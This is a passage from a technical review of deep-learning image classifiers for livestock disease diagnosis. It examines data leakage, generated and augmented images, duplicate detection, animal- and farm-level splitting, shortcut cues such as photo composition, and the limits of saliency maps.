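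The studies disagree partly because they use different baselines. The few-shot study measured its gains against training on real pictures alone. Several of Zhang and colleagues' generators also improved on that baseline, and lost their advantage only when compared with good ordinary augmentation. A livestock study should therefore compare generated pictures with both ordinary augmentation and real pictures alone.

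### Generated cattle pictures from 18 farms

Ayon, Hasib and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Detection of LSD and FMD in Cattle Using Ensemble Deep Learning*, used a GAN to add 1,500 images to 9,016 photographs from 18 farms in India, Brazil and the United States. The paper describes all 10,516 images, including the generated ones, as coming from the farms. An ensemble of three pretrained networks sorted images into six classes by vote, with an accuracy of 98.2 percent, or 37 errors in 2,052 test images.

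| Class | Real training pictures | Generated training pictures | Test pictures | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-and-mouth, foot | 1,050 | 500 | 388 | 98.2% |
| Foot-and-mouth, mouth | 1,050 | 500 | 388 | 97.7% |
| Lumpy skin disease | 500 | 500 | 250 | 98.0% |
| Healthy foot | 1,550 | 0 | 388 | 98.7% |
| Healthy mouth | 1,550 | 0 | 388 | 98.2% |
| Healthy skin | 1,000 | 0 | 250 | 98.4% |

By this account, the test set contained no generated pictures, so the recalls were measured on real cases. However, the paper's step-by-step procedure does not split the photographs into training and test sets before training the GAN. If the GAN was trained on all of them, the generated training pictures could include details of the test animals.

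The totals also raise the possibility that some generated pictures ended up in the test set. With the generated pictures included, each diseased class has exactly as many images as its healthy counterpart, both overall and in the test set. Adding the generated pictures before splitting the data would produce these totals, and would put about a fifth of those pictures in the test set. A deliberate design could produce the same totals, so the table may well be right.

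The study doesn't show that the generated pictures helped, because the team never trained without them. The team removed each of the three networks in turn, then the probability adjustment, and reported the accuracy each time. The paper still presents the low error rates as support for the generated pictures.

There was also little imbalance to correct. Healthy pictures outnumbered diseased ones by 1.5 to 1 for feet and mouths and by 2 to 1 for skin, and the smallest class had 500 real training pictures. Judging by the comparisons above, a network trained without correcting the imbalance would probably have done nearly as well. Because all 1,500 generated pictures showed disease, the network could also have learned to associate the slight artificial texture of GAN images with disease, which would not help it diagnose real cows.

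### The expanded Newcastle class

In their droppings study, Yang and colleagues used ordinary augmentation to expand the Newcastle class from 562 pictures to 2,307, about four versions of each original. After this augmentation, they split the whole dataset 7:2:1 into training, validation and test sets.

The size of the test set confirms that it contains altered copies. A tenth of the 562 original Newcastle photographs is about 56, but the paper lists 254 Newcastle test pictures. The published recalls fit 225 better (98.67 percent, for example, is 222 of 225), but even that is four times as many as the originals would supply.

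If the split was random, nearly all of these test pictures had another version in the training set. For a picture with three other versions, the chance that none of them went into training is 0.3³, or about 3 percent. A network could therefore get the answer right by recognising a particular dropping from a training picture that showed it at another angle. It could also have learned to label rotated or brightened pictures as Newcastle, because the team expanded only that class.

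The study's perfect Newcastle recall is therefore not evidence that the model would detect the disease in new birds. It also doesn't show that expanding the dataset helped, because the team never trained a network on the original 562 pictures for comparison. The reported gain from adding text is a less direct comparison than it appears, because the models with text were apparently tested on a different draw of pictures from the two networks that used pictures alone. The recalls of the picture-only networks are consistent with a test set of 985 pictures, 232 of them Newcastle, while those of the models with text are consistent with a test set of 982.

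*Early-fusion hybrid CNN-transformer models for multiclass ovarian tumor ultrasound classification* describes a sounder procedure. The researchers first divided the data by patient, then oversampled the rare tumours only in the training set, leaving the validation and test images unchanged. For the droppings, that would mean setting aside about 56 original Newcastle photographs, from birds that appear nowhere else in the data, and using them to test networks trained with and without the expansion. Even then, only a large gain would be detectable. If a network correctly identified 48 of the 56, the 95 percent confidence interval for its recall would run from about 74 to 94 percent.

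## When do the test images overlap with the training images?

Leakage happens when information from the test images reaches the training process, as with the altered Newcastle pictures in Yang and colleagues' test set. Livestock datasets also leak in several other ways, because researchers often build them from public collections, video, or a few animals on a few farms.

### Copies of the same photograph

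Public collections often contain the same picture more than once. *FecalFed* found that 7,743 of its 16,513 images of chicken droppings, or 47 percent, were duplicates. About 77 percent of the pictures from Roboflow were smaller copies of photographs in the Tanzanian collection. A developer who trained on the Tanzanian collection and tested on the Roboflow pictures, believing them to be independent, would mostly be testing on training images. Nineteen groups of identical pictures also had contradictory disease labels.

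A random split usually puts at least one copy of a duplicated test image in the training set. If 80 percent of the images are used for training, the chance is 80 percent even for a test image with only one other copy.

Augmenting images before splitting them creates many such copies, and one team may split a collection that another team augmented. For example, the larger of the two lumpy skin collections that Senthilkumar and colleagues used came already augmented. Anyone who splits a collection like this at random will probably put versions of the same photograph in both the training and test sets.

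Comparing files byte by byte finds only exact copies, since resizing a picture changes its bytes. A perceptual hash is a short code that stays nearly the same when a picture is resized or recompressed. One kind, the average hash, shrinks the picture to a small grey grid and records a 1 for each cell brighter than the average and a 0 for each darker one. *FecalFed* used a 256-bit average hash and a second hash based on the picture's coarse patterns, and treated two pictures as duplicates if they differed by at most five bits on both.

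A threshold for detecting duplicates that works for one image collection can fail on another. *AI-driven diagnosis of mpox using deep learning models* allowed differences of up to 10 bits between 64-bit image hashes and found 95 candidate pairs among 876 images, more than 80 of them with identical hashes. But Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, found that a 64-bit hash with a threshold of five bits flagged 93 percent of the test images in a chest X-ray collection that had no duplicates. X-rays of the same body part in the same pose look alike when reduced to 64 bits. Udders photographed from a fixed spot in a milking parlour could produce the same false alarms, so someone has to check the matches by eye.

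Mirrored copies are easy to miss. In *From benchmark to user*, Char, Sayed and colleagues (2026) found that 259 test images in a collection of mouth photographs had a near-duplicate in the training set. Of these, 124 matched in the original orientation and 135 matched only after a reflection or a half turn. Ordinary hashes compare images without flipping or rotating them, so some flipped copies may remain even in the cleaned droppings collection.

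### Video frames, animals and pens

Test images can overlap with training images when both include neighbouring frames from the same video, because these show the same animal in almost the same position. In *A Posture-Constrained Infrared Thermography Framework for Dairy Cow Mastitis Detection with DAT-YOLO26*, Bao, Jin and colleagues (2026) filmed cows walking past a thermal camera at 25 frames a second. They labelled over 7,000 frames from 200 cows, about 35 per cow, and divided them at random to tune the networks that locate the eye and udder. They warn that scores from these frames may be slightly optimistic. But they tested mastitis detection on 40 cows that were not used in development, so this overlap could not affect the diagnostic result.

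Photographs of the same animal taken days apart still show the same coat, build and scars, and often have the same label. In medical imaging, *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) cites an experiment on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease in which randomly dividing brain-scan slices, instead of keeping each patient's together, inflated test accuracy by 29 to 55 percent across four datasets. *Deep learning classification of reproductive tissue from ultrasound* reports that accuracy in sexing abalone looked too high until the researchers split the images by individual, after which it was about 60 percent.

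Animals in the same pen or on the same farm also share bedding, light and camera position, so keeping each animal's images on one side of the split doesn't remove this overlap. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a study of wildlife cameras, grouped related images before splitting them and found no near-duplicates across the split. However, 16 to 18 percent of the validation and test images still had the same camera view as a training image, with a different animal in it.

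### Twenty hens in six cages

Seo, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Poor-Laying Hen Identification by Integrating HVI Color-Space Transformation and Differentiable Histogram*, trained a network to use the colour and shape of hens' heads and legs to identify those that lay few eggs. Poor laying isn't a disease, but the study shows how few independent units a large dataset can contain. The team cropped 10,523 pictures of heads and legs from 1,794 video frames, all showing the same 20 hens on one day, in six cages with one fixed camera each. By the design-effect formula, these pictures are equivalent to only about 40 independent ones if ρ is 0.5.

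The hens lived in only six cages, and all the hens in a cage had the same label. Three cages held good layers and three held poor layers, including one poor layer that lived alone. A network could therefore classify an image correctly by recognising the cage, without using any features of the hen.

The team first split the data by frame, with 1,440 frames for training, 177 for validation and 177 for testing. All crops from one frame stayed in the same set, but the same hens and cages appeared in both the training and test sets. The network sorted crops into four classes (the head or leg of a good or poor layer) with an average F1 of 95 percent.

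The team then held out whole cages, training on four and testing on the other two, one of each kind, and did this three times. F1 was 94.8 percent on separate recordings from the training cages and 60.5 percent on the unseen cages. Even 60.5 percent overstates how well the network recognized laying status, because a network that always told heads from legs but guessed the laying status would score about 50 percent. For legs, the AUC on unseen cages was 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

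Leakage may not explain the whole fall. One of the three rounds also held out the only two cages filmed with a particular camera model, and the network had only four cages to learn from. However, the team found that a simple classifier could identify the cage from the network's internal features 83 percent of the time. The information was therefore available to the network, though the network may not have relied on it.

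### Cattle photographed over six years

*BoviShift* (Shagor, Tonmoy and Miah, 2026) compared four ways of splitting a collection of cattle photographs. The study measures physical traits (weight, age, height, breed and coat colour), not disease, so we can't use its figures to estimate how much leakage would inflate a diagnostic score.

The collection covers 2,657 cattle that a Bangladeshi marketplace listed for sale from 2021 to 2026. Nearly all are bulls raised for beef, with four photographs each, and no animal appears in more than one year. The team fine-tuned the same pretrained network, ResNet-50, under each split:

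- Image-random: photographs from 2021 to 2024, divided at random. Of the 913 test cattle, 899 also appeared in training.
- Cattle-disjoint: the same years, with all of an animal's photographs in one set. The test set had 288 cattle.
- Future 2025: training on 2021 to 2023, validation on 2024, and testing on 342 cattle from 2025.
- Future 2026: training on 2021 to 2024, validation on 2025, and testing on 381 cattle from 2026.

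The table gives macro-F1 for breed and colour, where higher is better, and the average error for the other traits, where lower is better. The "per animal" columns average the network's predictions over each animal's photographs. Figures in brackets are the scores from always predicting the most common class or the average value in the training set.

| Trait | Image-random, per image | Cattle-disjoint, per image | Cattle-disjoint, per animal | Future 2025, per animal | Future 2026, per animal |
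|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breed, F1 | 0.500 | 0.440 | 0.469 (0.145) | 0.402 (0.234) | 0.312 (0.144) |
| Coat colour, F1 | 0.885 | 0.896 | 0.910 (0.372) | 0.920 (0.340) | 0.657 (0.329) |
| Weight error, kg | 35.3 | 36.8 | 33.8 (53.2) | 64.4 (61.1) | 38.9 (64.5) |
| Age error, months | 2.29 | 2.42 | 2.40 (2.75) | 2.82 (2.79) | 2.97 (3.02) |
| Height error, inches | 1.95 | 1.75 | 1.60 (2.60) | 2.33 (3.38) | 1.82 (3.44) |

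Keeping the training and test animals separate made surprisingly little difference. Breed F1 fell by 0.06 and the weight error rose by 1.6 kg, but results for colour and height improved slightly. The weight error under the cattle-disjoint split had a standard deviation of 12 kg across training runs, so the 1.6 kg rise is weak evidence of a real effect. Shagor and colleagues decline to give a single "leakage penalty" because the two splits also tested different animals and they drew each split only once.

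The cattle and hen results may differ because of the number of animals. Memorising individuals would help a network less with more than 1,300 cattle than with 20 hens and hundreds of pictures of each. This is a guess, because the two studies also differ in task, camera and setting.

Testing on later years changed the results more, but not in a consistent direction. In 2025 the average weight error was 64.4 kg, worse than predicting the average weight for every animal. One of the three training runs had an error of only 45.9 kg, so part of the problem was unstable training. In 2026 the error was back down to 38.9 kg, although that figure comes from a single run.

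Accuracy on coat colour held steady in 2025 but fell sharply in 2026. The network only had to tell red coats from others, which shouldn't become harder from one year to the next, so a change in the photographs or the labelling seems more likely than a change in the cattle. The mix of breeds did change, though, with Sahiwal cattle rising from 1.5 percent of the animals in 2025 to 13.5 percent in 2026. The height results look better than they should when compared with guessing, because the marketplace apparently measured height differently in 2021, which raised the training average.

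Splitting the images by animal therefore isn't enough to predict performance in a later year. The error in predicted weight was about 34 kg with that split, but nearly twice that on the 2025 cattle. Shagor and colleagues recommend splitting by animal, also testing on images from a later year, and reporting several training runs.

### Udder images without a list of cows

*Deep Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Infrared-Thermography-Based CMT-Status Classification* (Elmaria, Badr and colleagues, 2026) used 976 thermal images of 488 dairy cows in Egypt, nominally one of each side of the udder. Both images of a cow were labelled with her result on the California Mastitis Test, a cow-side milk test for inflammation. If the left side is in the training set and the right side is in the test set, the network has already been trained on a similar image with the same label.

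The team tried to prevent this by grouping images with an identifier from the archive that was meant to represent the cow. But it had no list of cows to check the identifier against, so it could not verify that the groups separated the cows. In five-fold cross-validation, the convolutional network DenseNet-121 had the highest average AUC, 0.914.

The team repeated its comparisons between networks using a design effect to allow for possible overlap, assuming two images per cow and a correlation of 0.3 to 0.7 between them. The differences in this table come from the pooled cross-validation predictions.

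| DenseNet-121 against | AUC advantage | Result of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 0.012 | Not significant even before it |
| ResNet-50 | 0.026 | No longer significant at correlations of 0.5 or more |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.075 | Still significant |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.099 | Still significant |
| ViT-B/16, a transformer | 0.213 | Still significant |
| Swin-Tiny, a transformer | 0.275 | Still significant |

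The advantage of convolutional networks over transformers held up, as did DenseNet-121's lead over the two smaller convolutional networks, but its lead over ResNet-50 did not. The results that held up apply only to the study's training settings, which all seven networks shared and which may have suited the transformers poorly.

The correction widens the confidence intervals but leaves the AUC at 0.914, so it would not remove any increase in the AUC caused by leakage. This limitation matters more than any of these rankings. Elmaria and colleagues therefore describe their result as image-level in the conclusion.

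They also tested DenseNet-121 on 85 cows from another farm, none of which were in the main dataset. The AUC was 0.656 and accuracy was 60 percent (51 of 85). Labeling every cow healthy would have been 53 percent accurate. The drop in AUC from 0.914 combines the effects of any leakage, the new farm and the later date, and there is no way to separate them in this study.

### Do duplicates always raise the score?

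Char and colleagues audited a detector that identifies six conditions in mouth photographs, including ulcers and tooth decay. Their results are good evidence that duplicated images did not inflate its score. The 259 duplicated images made up 17 percent of the test set, yet removing them changed the mean average precision only from 0.771 to 0.772. The 95 percent interval for the change was −0.012 to +0.014. The team also removed 259 comparable images that had no duplicate, repeating this 10,000 times, and the changes were of similar size.

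One likely reason is that only 22 percent of the duplicated photographs had identical labels on both copies, so a network that had memorised the training labels would often get the test copy wrong. In pairs where training could have shown the picture in the same orientation as the test image, the detector's answers matched the training labels better than the test labels. This finding was exploratory, and the pattern reversed in the other pairs for no known reason. The detector also scored lower on the duplicated images (0.660) than on the rest, so they may have been harder, which could hide an advantage from having seen them in training.

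An audit of a popular collection of brain-tumour scans had a similar result. Vangala and colleagues found that 28.8 percent of the test images had a near-copy in the training set, but removing those test images changed balanced accuracy by only 0.009 on average across nine networks. However, the remaining test images still shared patients with the training set. Of the test images that the team could trace to a patient, 95.5 percent came from someone who also appeared in training.

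Neither audit retrained its networks without the overlap, so neither shows how accurate they would be without it. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, another study of brain tumours, did retrain its models, keeping all copies of an image and all images from a patient on the same side of the split. Accuracy fell by about 3 to 8 percentage points in most of the models. It hardly changed on test images that had no copy or shared patient in the training set, which suggests that leakage caused the drop.

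An earlier version of that paper compared leaked with clean test images and estimated the effect at less than half a point. The revised version withdraws the estimate because the two groups of images also came from different sources and the search for duplicates was incomplete. So a small change after deleting duplicates from the test set is weak evidence that leakage did no harm.

Duplicates in livestock collections may also raise a network's test score more than those in the mouth photographs. Among the thousands of duplicated images of droppings in *FecalFed*, only 19 groups had contradictory labels, so a label memorised from a training image would nearly always match the label on its test copy.

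### Choosing a model on the test pictures

A test set that shares no animals with the training set can still give inflated scores if a team uses it to pick the best of several networks. Senthilkumar and colleagues compared their ten networks on the same pictures that they used for the reported scores. If ten networks were all truly 90 percent accurate and made independent errors on 102 test pictures, the best would score about 94 percent on average, by luck. Real networks tend to fail on the same pictures, which makes the effect smaller.

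A contaminated validation set can also distort the choice of model. In the mouth study, 17 percent of the validation images also had near-duplicates in the training set. The developers kept the version of the detector that beat the runner-up by 0.0011 on the validation score. Removing the duplicates lowered its score by 0.0047, about four times that margin, so another version might have scored higher without them.

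### How to split the images

The following procedure deals with all these routes, provided that the team knows where its pictures came from.

1. Collect the original pictures, without augmented versions, and record the animal, pen, farm, date and video for each one.
2. Search the whole collection for copies, including mirrored and rotated ones, and inspect the matches by eye. Keep one copy of each picture, and resolve or discard any with contradictory labels.
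3. Put pictures in the same group if they show the same animal, come from the same video, or are near-duplicates. If picture A nearly matches B, and B shows the same cow as C, all three belong together. Valerio and Ticona kept near-duplicates in the same fold for this reason.
4. Assign whole groups to training, validation or testing, with some cases of each disease in every set. Use animals as the groups to test performance on new animals from the same farms, and whole farms to test performance on new farms.
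5. Augment only the training pictures.
6. Make every choice on the validation set, and use the test set once.
7. Repeat the search for copies across the finished sets, and report how many animals and farms each set contains.

*The Combined Use of Automated Milking System and Sensor Data*, a study of lameness in dairy cows, grouped records by both cow and farm in step 4. It first held out 20 percent of the records, split by cow, then held out each of its ten farms in turn. *MLHNet-Lung*, a study of lung scans, shows steps 5 and 6. The researchers divided the original images first, then expanded the 1,300 training images to 5,200, and used the test set only after choosing the final network. But they had no patient identifiers, so different scans of one patient could still have fallen on both sides of the split.

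Livestock teams often have no record of which animal each image shows. The safest option is then to group images by the largest unit on record, such as the farm or the day of the visit, when splitting them into training and test sets. A paper should also state which unit it used. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of dental imaging, found that only four of 16 publications confirmed that they had split by patient.

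Grouping images by animal can leave very little to test on when a disease is rare. If 40 pictures of foot-and-mouth disease come from four cattle, a random split can put eight pictures in the test set, while a grouped split may put only one animal there. The team can instead train on all the animals but one, test on that one, and repeat this for every animal, as *When Multi-Sensor Fusion Fails to Generalize* (2026) did for cattle posture. This tests the classifier on every case, but with only four cattle, the 95 percent confidence interval for its recall would run from 40 to 100 percent even if it recognised the disease in all of them.

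## Can a classifier learn the photograph instead of the disease?

A classifier can learn little about disease and still do well on animals that were absent from its training set, even when the data contain no duplicates. When each disease in a collection comes from its own source, differences in how people took the pictures may be enough to predict the label. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut because it accompanies a class in the dataset but isn't part of the disease. In the hen study, every bird in a cage had the same label, so the look of the cage was a shortcut to laying status. Public disease collections are at greater risk of shortcuts because people often assemble them one disease at a time.

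### How uneven sources create shortcuts

Suppose a team builds a collection of 1,000 cattle photographs from three sources. The numbers are invented.

| Class | Breed website | Farmers' phones | Veterinary archive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 570 | 30 | 0 | 600 |
| Lumpy skin disease | 20 | 270 | 10 | 300 |
| Foot-and-mouth disease | 0 | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The website pictures show whole animals from the side on mown grass, the phone pictures show cows at various distances in yards and pasture, and the archive pictures are flash close-ups of mouths. A program that recognised only a picture's source, without using any lesions, and always answered with that source's most common class would classify 935 pictures correctly (570 + 270 + 95). Its balanced accuracy would be 0.93 and its recall for foot-and-mouth disease 0.95.

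A classifier can usually recognise a photograph's source easily. Framing, background, light, sharpness and compression affect the whole picture, so their effects largely remain after it is shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels, while a nodule in a wide shot may then cover fewer than four pixels. Training strengthens whatever features lower the loss, and the labels don't mark which features belong to the disease.

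Class weights don't help, because 95 of the 100 foot-and-mouth pictures still come from the archive. Splitting by animal doesn't help either, since all three sources appear in both the training and test sets. The solution is to have the same proportion of each class in every source. If every source supplied 60 percent healthy animals, 30 percent lumpy skin disease and 10 percent foot-and-mouth disease, the source would reveal nothing about the label. The best guess based on the source alone would always be "healthy", with a balanced accuracy of 0.33.

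Some medical image classifiers have learned incidental features of the scans instead of signs of disease. *SpurBreast* (2025) arranged breast MRI scans so that the scanner's magnet strength correlated with the label. The resulting model labelled every scan from a 1.5-tesla machine as showing a tumour and every scan from a 3-tesla machine as clear. Some other features had a weaker effect when arranged in the same way, and test accuracy stayed above 70 percent, so a correlated cue does not always determine the prediction. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) describes earlier work in which a model recognised horses by a watermark from the pictures' source.

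The Tanzanian droppings dataset may have a similar weakness. The team inoculated chickens to obtain pictures for the Newcastle disease and salmonella classes, so if the other two classes came from ordinary flocks, a classifier could use the litter or flooring to help predict the label.

Ayon and colleagues sensibly matched each diseased class in their cattle pictures with healthy examples of the same body part, so a close-up of a mouth doesn't by itself indicate foot-and-mouth disease. However, they photographed under both daylight and artificial light, and their dataset table gives counts by class but not by farm or lighting. If sick animals were photographed indoors more often than healthy ones, a classifier could still use the colour of the light as a shortcut.

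### A warning from crop photographs

Plant scientists met this problem earlier in PlantVillage, a collection of 54,305 photographs of single leaves in 38 classes of crop and disease, taken with one camera against a grey or black background. Many networks have scored above 98 percent on it. Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, trained a simple classifier on only eight pixels from each picture, four at the corners and four at the middles of the sides. It reached 49.0 percent accuracy, compared with 2.6 percent for random guessing. The same procedure on handwritten digits with uniform backgrounds reached 11.7 percent, close to the 10 percent expected by chance.

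Noyan attributes the result mainly to conditions such as lighting and the photographer's habits, which varied from class to class. These affect the leaf as well as the background, so removing the background may not eliminate them. Noyan also tried predicting the class from a single number, the picture's blur, and was right 11.7 percent of the time for whole pictures and 10.0 percent for leaves alone. This is weaker evidence than the eight-pixel result, because the classes differ in size and always guessing the largest would also beat the 2.6 percent expected from random guessing.

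The eight-pixel experiment shows that the dataset contains a usable cue, but not that a network trained on whole photographs relies on it. In *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0*, Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026) investigated this by training a network on whole photographs from 15 PlantVillage classes, then testing it on the leaves and backgrounds separately. Accuracy was 99.0 percent on the original photographs, 96.6 percent on leaves alone and 23.6 percent on backgrounds alone. Always naming the largest class would score about 15.5 percent, so the backgrounds helped a little.

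Ordinary networks may depend on the background more than this one did, because Molhi and colleagues trained it partly on leaves with no background or an artificial one to weaken the shortcut. They report three-way results only for this final network. Their method also separated leaf from background by colour, so some brown or yellow diseased tissue could have ended up in the "background" pictures.

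Testing a classifier on image backgrounds can give misleading results when the classes are unequal in size. In *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026) trained four convolutional networks on each of eight plant datasets and tested them on patches of 20 × 20 pixels, mostly background. On DeepWeeds, a set of Australian weed images, accuracy on the patches was 51.7 percent, compared with 11.1 percent for random guessing among nine classes. Accuracy fell to about chance when the test set had equal numbers of each class, so the networks had apparently labeled most patches as a common class. On OpenSprayer, a two-class weed dataset, accuracy stayed above chance after balancing, so the patches did contain information about the label. Background tests should therefore use balanced accuracy.

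### Cattle photographs reduced to sixteen pixels

The best evidence on livestock disease comes from Valerio and Ticona, whose September 2026 study compared six pretrained networks and measured how much of the task they could do without a visible lesion. They developed their classifiers on the Kaggle collection and tested them on two Zenodo records. One is the folder of lumpy and normal skin pictures, and the other is FMD Cattle, which has 380 files with captions that name a body part.

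The clean-up removed 51 percent of the images. It took out duplicates, augmented copies, drawings, unreadable files, images of other species, and images with watermarks, logos or captions. The Kaggle foot-and-mouth class lost 81 percent of its images.

| Class | Kaggle, before | Kaggle, after | Zenodo, before | Zenodo, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1,291 | 753 | 870 | 703 |
| Lumpy skin disease | 1,207 | 380 | 322 | 179 |
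| Foot-and-mouth disease | 746 | 144 | 207 | 103 |
| Total | 3,244 | 1,277 | 1,399 | 985 |

The sources were still unevenly spread across the classes. All the external pictures of lumpy skin disease came from one of the two Zenodo records, all those of foot-and-mouth disease came from the other, and only the healthy class included pictures from both.

Valerio and Ticona kept all six networks frozen and, for the external test, averaged the probabilities from each network's 25 final layers. They chose their reference network from the development results and saved that choice with a timestamp before testing on the 985 external pictures. They ran the classifiers on those pictures once and made no further adjustments.

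| Network | Type | Balanced accuracy, development | Balanced accuracy, external |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 0.913 | 0.906 |
| ViT-B/16 AugReg | Transformer | 0.909 | 0.894 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | Convolutional | 0.884 | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Convolutional | 0.904 | 0.878 |
| ResNet50-BiT | Convolutional | 0.887 | 0.872 |
| MAE ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 0.868 | 0.819 |

The best and worst networks differ only in their pretraining. CLIP learned to match about 400 million web images with their captions, while MAE learned to fill in hidden parts of images. MAE-type networks usually need fine-tuning to do well, so freezing the weights put MAE at a disadvantage. The top three networks were too close to separate statistically.

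The networks detected all, or all but one, of the 103 foot-and-mouth cases. Recall ranged from 0.860 to 0.899 for lumpy skin disease and from 0.585 to 0.819 for healthy animals. The networks therefore missed few sick animals but raised many false alarms. CLIP's published scores are consistent with about 55 false foot-and-mouth diagnoses and 103 correct ones, which would make its precision about 0.65.

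These results alone would suggest that the networks recognise foot-and-mouth disease very well. Valerio and Ticona then repeated the procedure with much poorer inputs. They shrank each photograph to a 4 × 4 grid of coloured blocks (48 numbers), too coarse to show any blister or nodule. They also tried larger thumbnails, a colour histogram (a count of how often different colour values occur), and six numbers giving the mean and spread of red, green and blue. They trained the same kind of final layer on each type of input, using the same folds.

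| Input | Balanced accuracy, external |
|---|---|
| Full pictures, best network | 0.906 |
| Full pictures, worst network | 0.819 |
| 8 × 8 thumbnail | 0.567 |
| 16 × 16 thumbnail | 0.564 |
| Colour histogram | 0.535 |
| 4 × 4 thumbnail | 0.527 |
| Six colour statistics | 0.489 |
| Shuffled training labels | 0.374 |
| Guessing | 0.333 |

The classifier trained on 4 × 4 thumbnails detected 67 of the 103 foot-and-mouth cases (65 percent, interval about 55 to 74 percent). When the training labels were shuffled, the same pipeline fell almost to chance. This rules out a fault in the procedure, so the thumbnails must have contained information about the classes.

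The classifier using the six colour statistics detected 67 percent of the lumpy skin cases but only 37 percent of the foot-and-mouth cases. The one using the 8 × 8 thumbnail detected 50 percent of the lumpy skin cases and 71 percent of the foot-and-mouth cases. Valerio and Ticona attribute this difference to how people photograph the two diseases. Pictures of lumpy skin disease tend to show the animal at a distance, against pasture and sky, which gives them typical colours. Pictures of foot-and-mouth disease tend to be close-ups of a mouth held open by gloved hands, which gives them a typical layout. Increasing the thumbnail to 16 × 16 did not improve detection, so the useful information was in the overall composition.

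### What the thumbnail result proves

The control shows that a classifier can do a substantial part of this task with no lesion in view, but not that the six networks worked that way. They may have recognised blisters and ignored the gloves, and Valerio and Ticona say they can't tell which from their measurements.

The paper describes the gap in balanced accuracy between the 4 × 4 thumbnail and the full networks, 0.292 to 0.380, as the most that lesions can have added. That limit applies only to what lesions add beyond composition, because a network that ignored composition and recognised lesions could in principle reach the same 0.906. Part of the gap could also come from finer shortcuts, such as the texture of a glove, which sixteen blocks are too coarse to show. The gap is therefore a poor estimate of how much the networks have learned about disease.

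The thumbnail's score is more troubling because it comes from the external pictures. The classifier learned composition from the Kaggle collection, and this still worked on two records from elsewhere. External validation catches shortcuts that differ between sources, such as a watermark or the floor of one barn, but it can miss a shortcut that comes from how people usually photograph a disease. Anyone who documents foot-and-mouth disease, whether in India or Peru, is likely to open the animal's mouth and move in close, while few people photograph the inside of a healthy mouth.

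The full networks lost only 0.003 to 0.049 in balanced accuracy between the development and external sets. A loss this small would also be expected if the networks had learned a convention that both collections share, so it is weaker evidence than usual that they learned the disease.

Photographs taken on a farm may not follow this convention. A farmer may photograph a healthy cow's mouth because she is drooling, and a network that relied on composition would classify the picture as foot-and-mouth disease. The FMD Cattle record offers a partial test, because 173 of its files show healthy animals, often the same body parts as the diseased ones. If a network labels many of these healthy close-ups as foot-and-mouth disease, it is probably relying on composition. The published recalls combine them with the other healthy pictures. The match in body parts is also imperfect, because the healthy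 files most often show udders and muzzles (59 each), while the diseased files most often show the dental pad (51) and tongue (28).

A classifier can misjudge unusually framed photographs without having learned a shortcut. Saqib and colleagues' classifier labelled some cows with lumpy skin disease as healthy when they were photographed from a distance, but the nodules may have been too small to detect after the images were shrunk. To show that framing itself matters, a team would need pictures in which the framing changes but the lesion stays equally visible.

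### What saliency maps can and cannot show

Many papers try to rule out shortcuts with saliency maps, which colour the parts of a picture that most affected the classifier's answer. Grad-CAM, a common method for convolutional networks, combines the feature maps of the last convolutional layer:

saliency = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … )

Each A is a feature map, and its weight w is the average change in the chosen class's score when a value in that map rises slightly. The result is coarse. If the last maps are 7 × 7, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels of the shrunken photograph, an area far larger than a nodule photographed from a distance.

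A saliency map can look plausible but be meaningless, because some methods highlight edges or contrast in the picture regardless of what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) therefore proposed replacing the network's learned weights with random ones and computing the map again. If the map barely changes, it can't explain what the network learned.

Valerio and Ticona ran this check on pictures that all six networks had classified correctly. They compared maps by correlation, where 1 means identical patterns. Maps from two halves of the 25 final layers had correlations of 0.950 to 0.983, which is the baseline for two maps of the same picture. After they randomised the final layer, the correlation with the original map fell to between 0.025 and 0.191. Randomising only the last block of the pretrained network lowered it to between −0.070 and 0.105. The maps therefore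 depended on the trained network.

LeGrad, another method they tried on the transformers, did worse. Randomising the last block changed the predicted class in 4 to 8 of 12 pictures, depending on the network, yet the new maps still correlated with the original maps at 0.938 to 0.958. They left LeGrad out of their main figure because maps that barely changed when the prediction did were a poor explanation of it.

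Passing the check is a weak guarantee. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task and data used, and noted that the correct map is generally unknown. The check also can't show whether a network has learned the disease or a shortcut. A network that associated gloves with foot-and-mouth disease would produce maps that highlighted gloves, and it would still pass because those maps would change when its weights did. Testing whether the maps fall on lesions would require lesion outlines drawn by specialists, which neither cattle collection has.

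Saliency maps can miss a shortcut that isn't confined to one part of the image. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays and dog photographs. Saliency maps usually highlighted the tag when it was in the picture but did not reliably reveal the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag in networks that did not rely on it, so they could cause false alarms.

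The team then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Those who did not know which cue to suspect never conclusively rejected the faulty classifiers, whatever explanation they saw. Among people who knew about the possible cues, saliency maps still did not lead to rejection, and only a method that tests for a named concept did. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, evaluates explanation methods differently and concludes that some may detect cues that nobody suspected.

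A map of a test picture also can't show a cue that is missing from that picture. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers added a red square to training pictures of sheep, and the network then mistook an ordinary sheep for a cow because the square was absent. Similarly, a network that has learned to associate gloves with foot-and-mouth disease may miss a case in a farmer's photograph that has no gloves in it, and the map won't show why.

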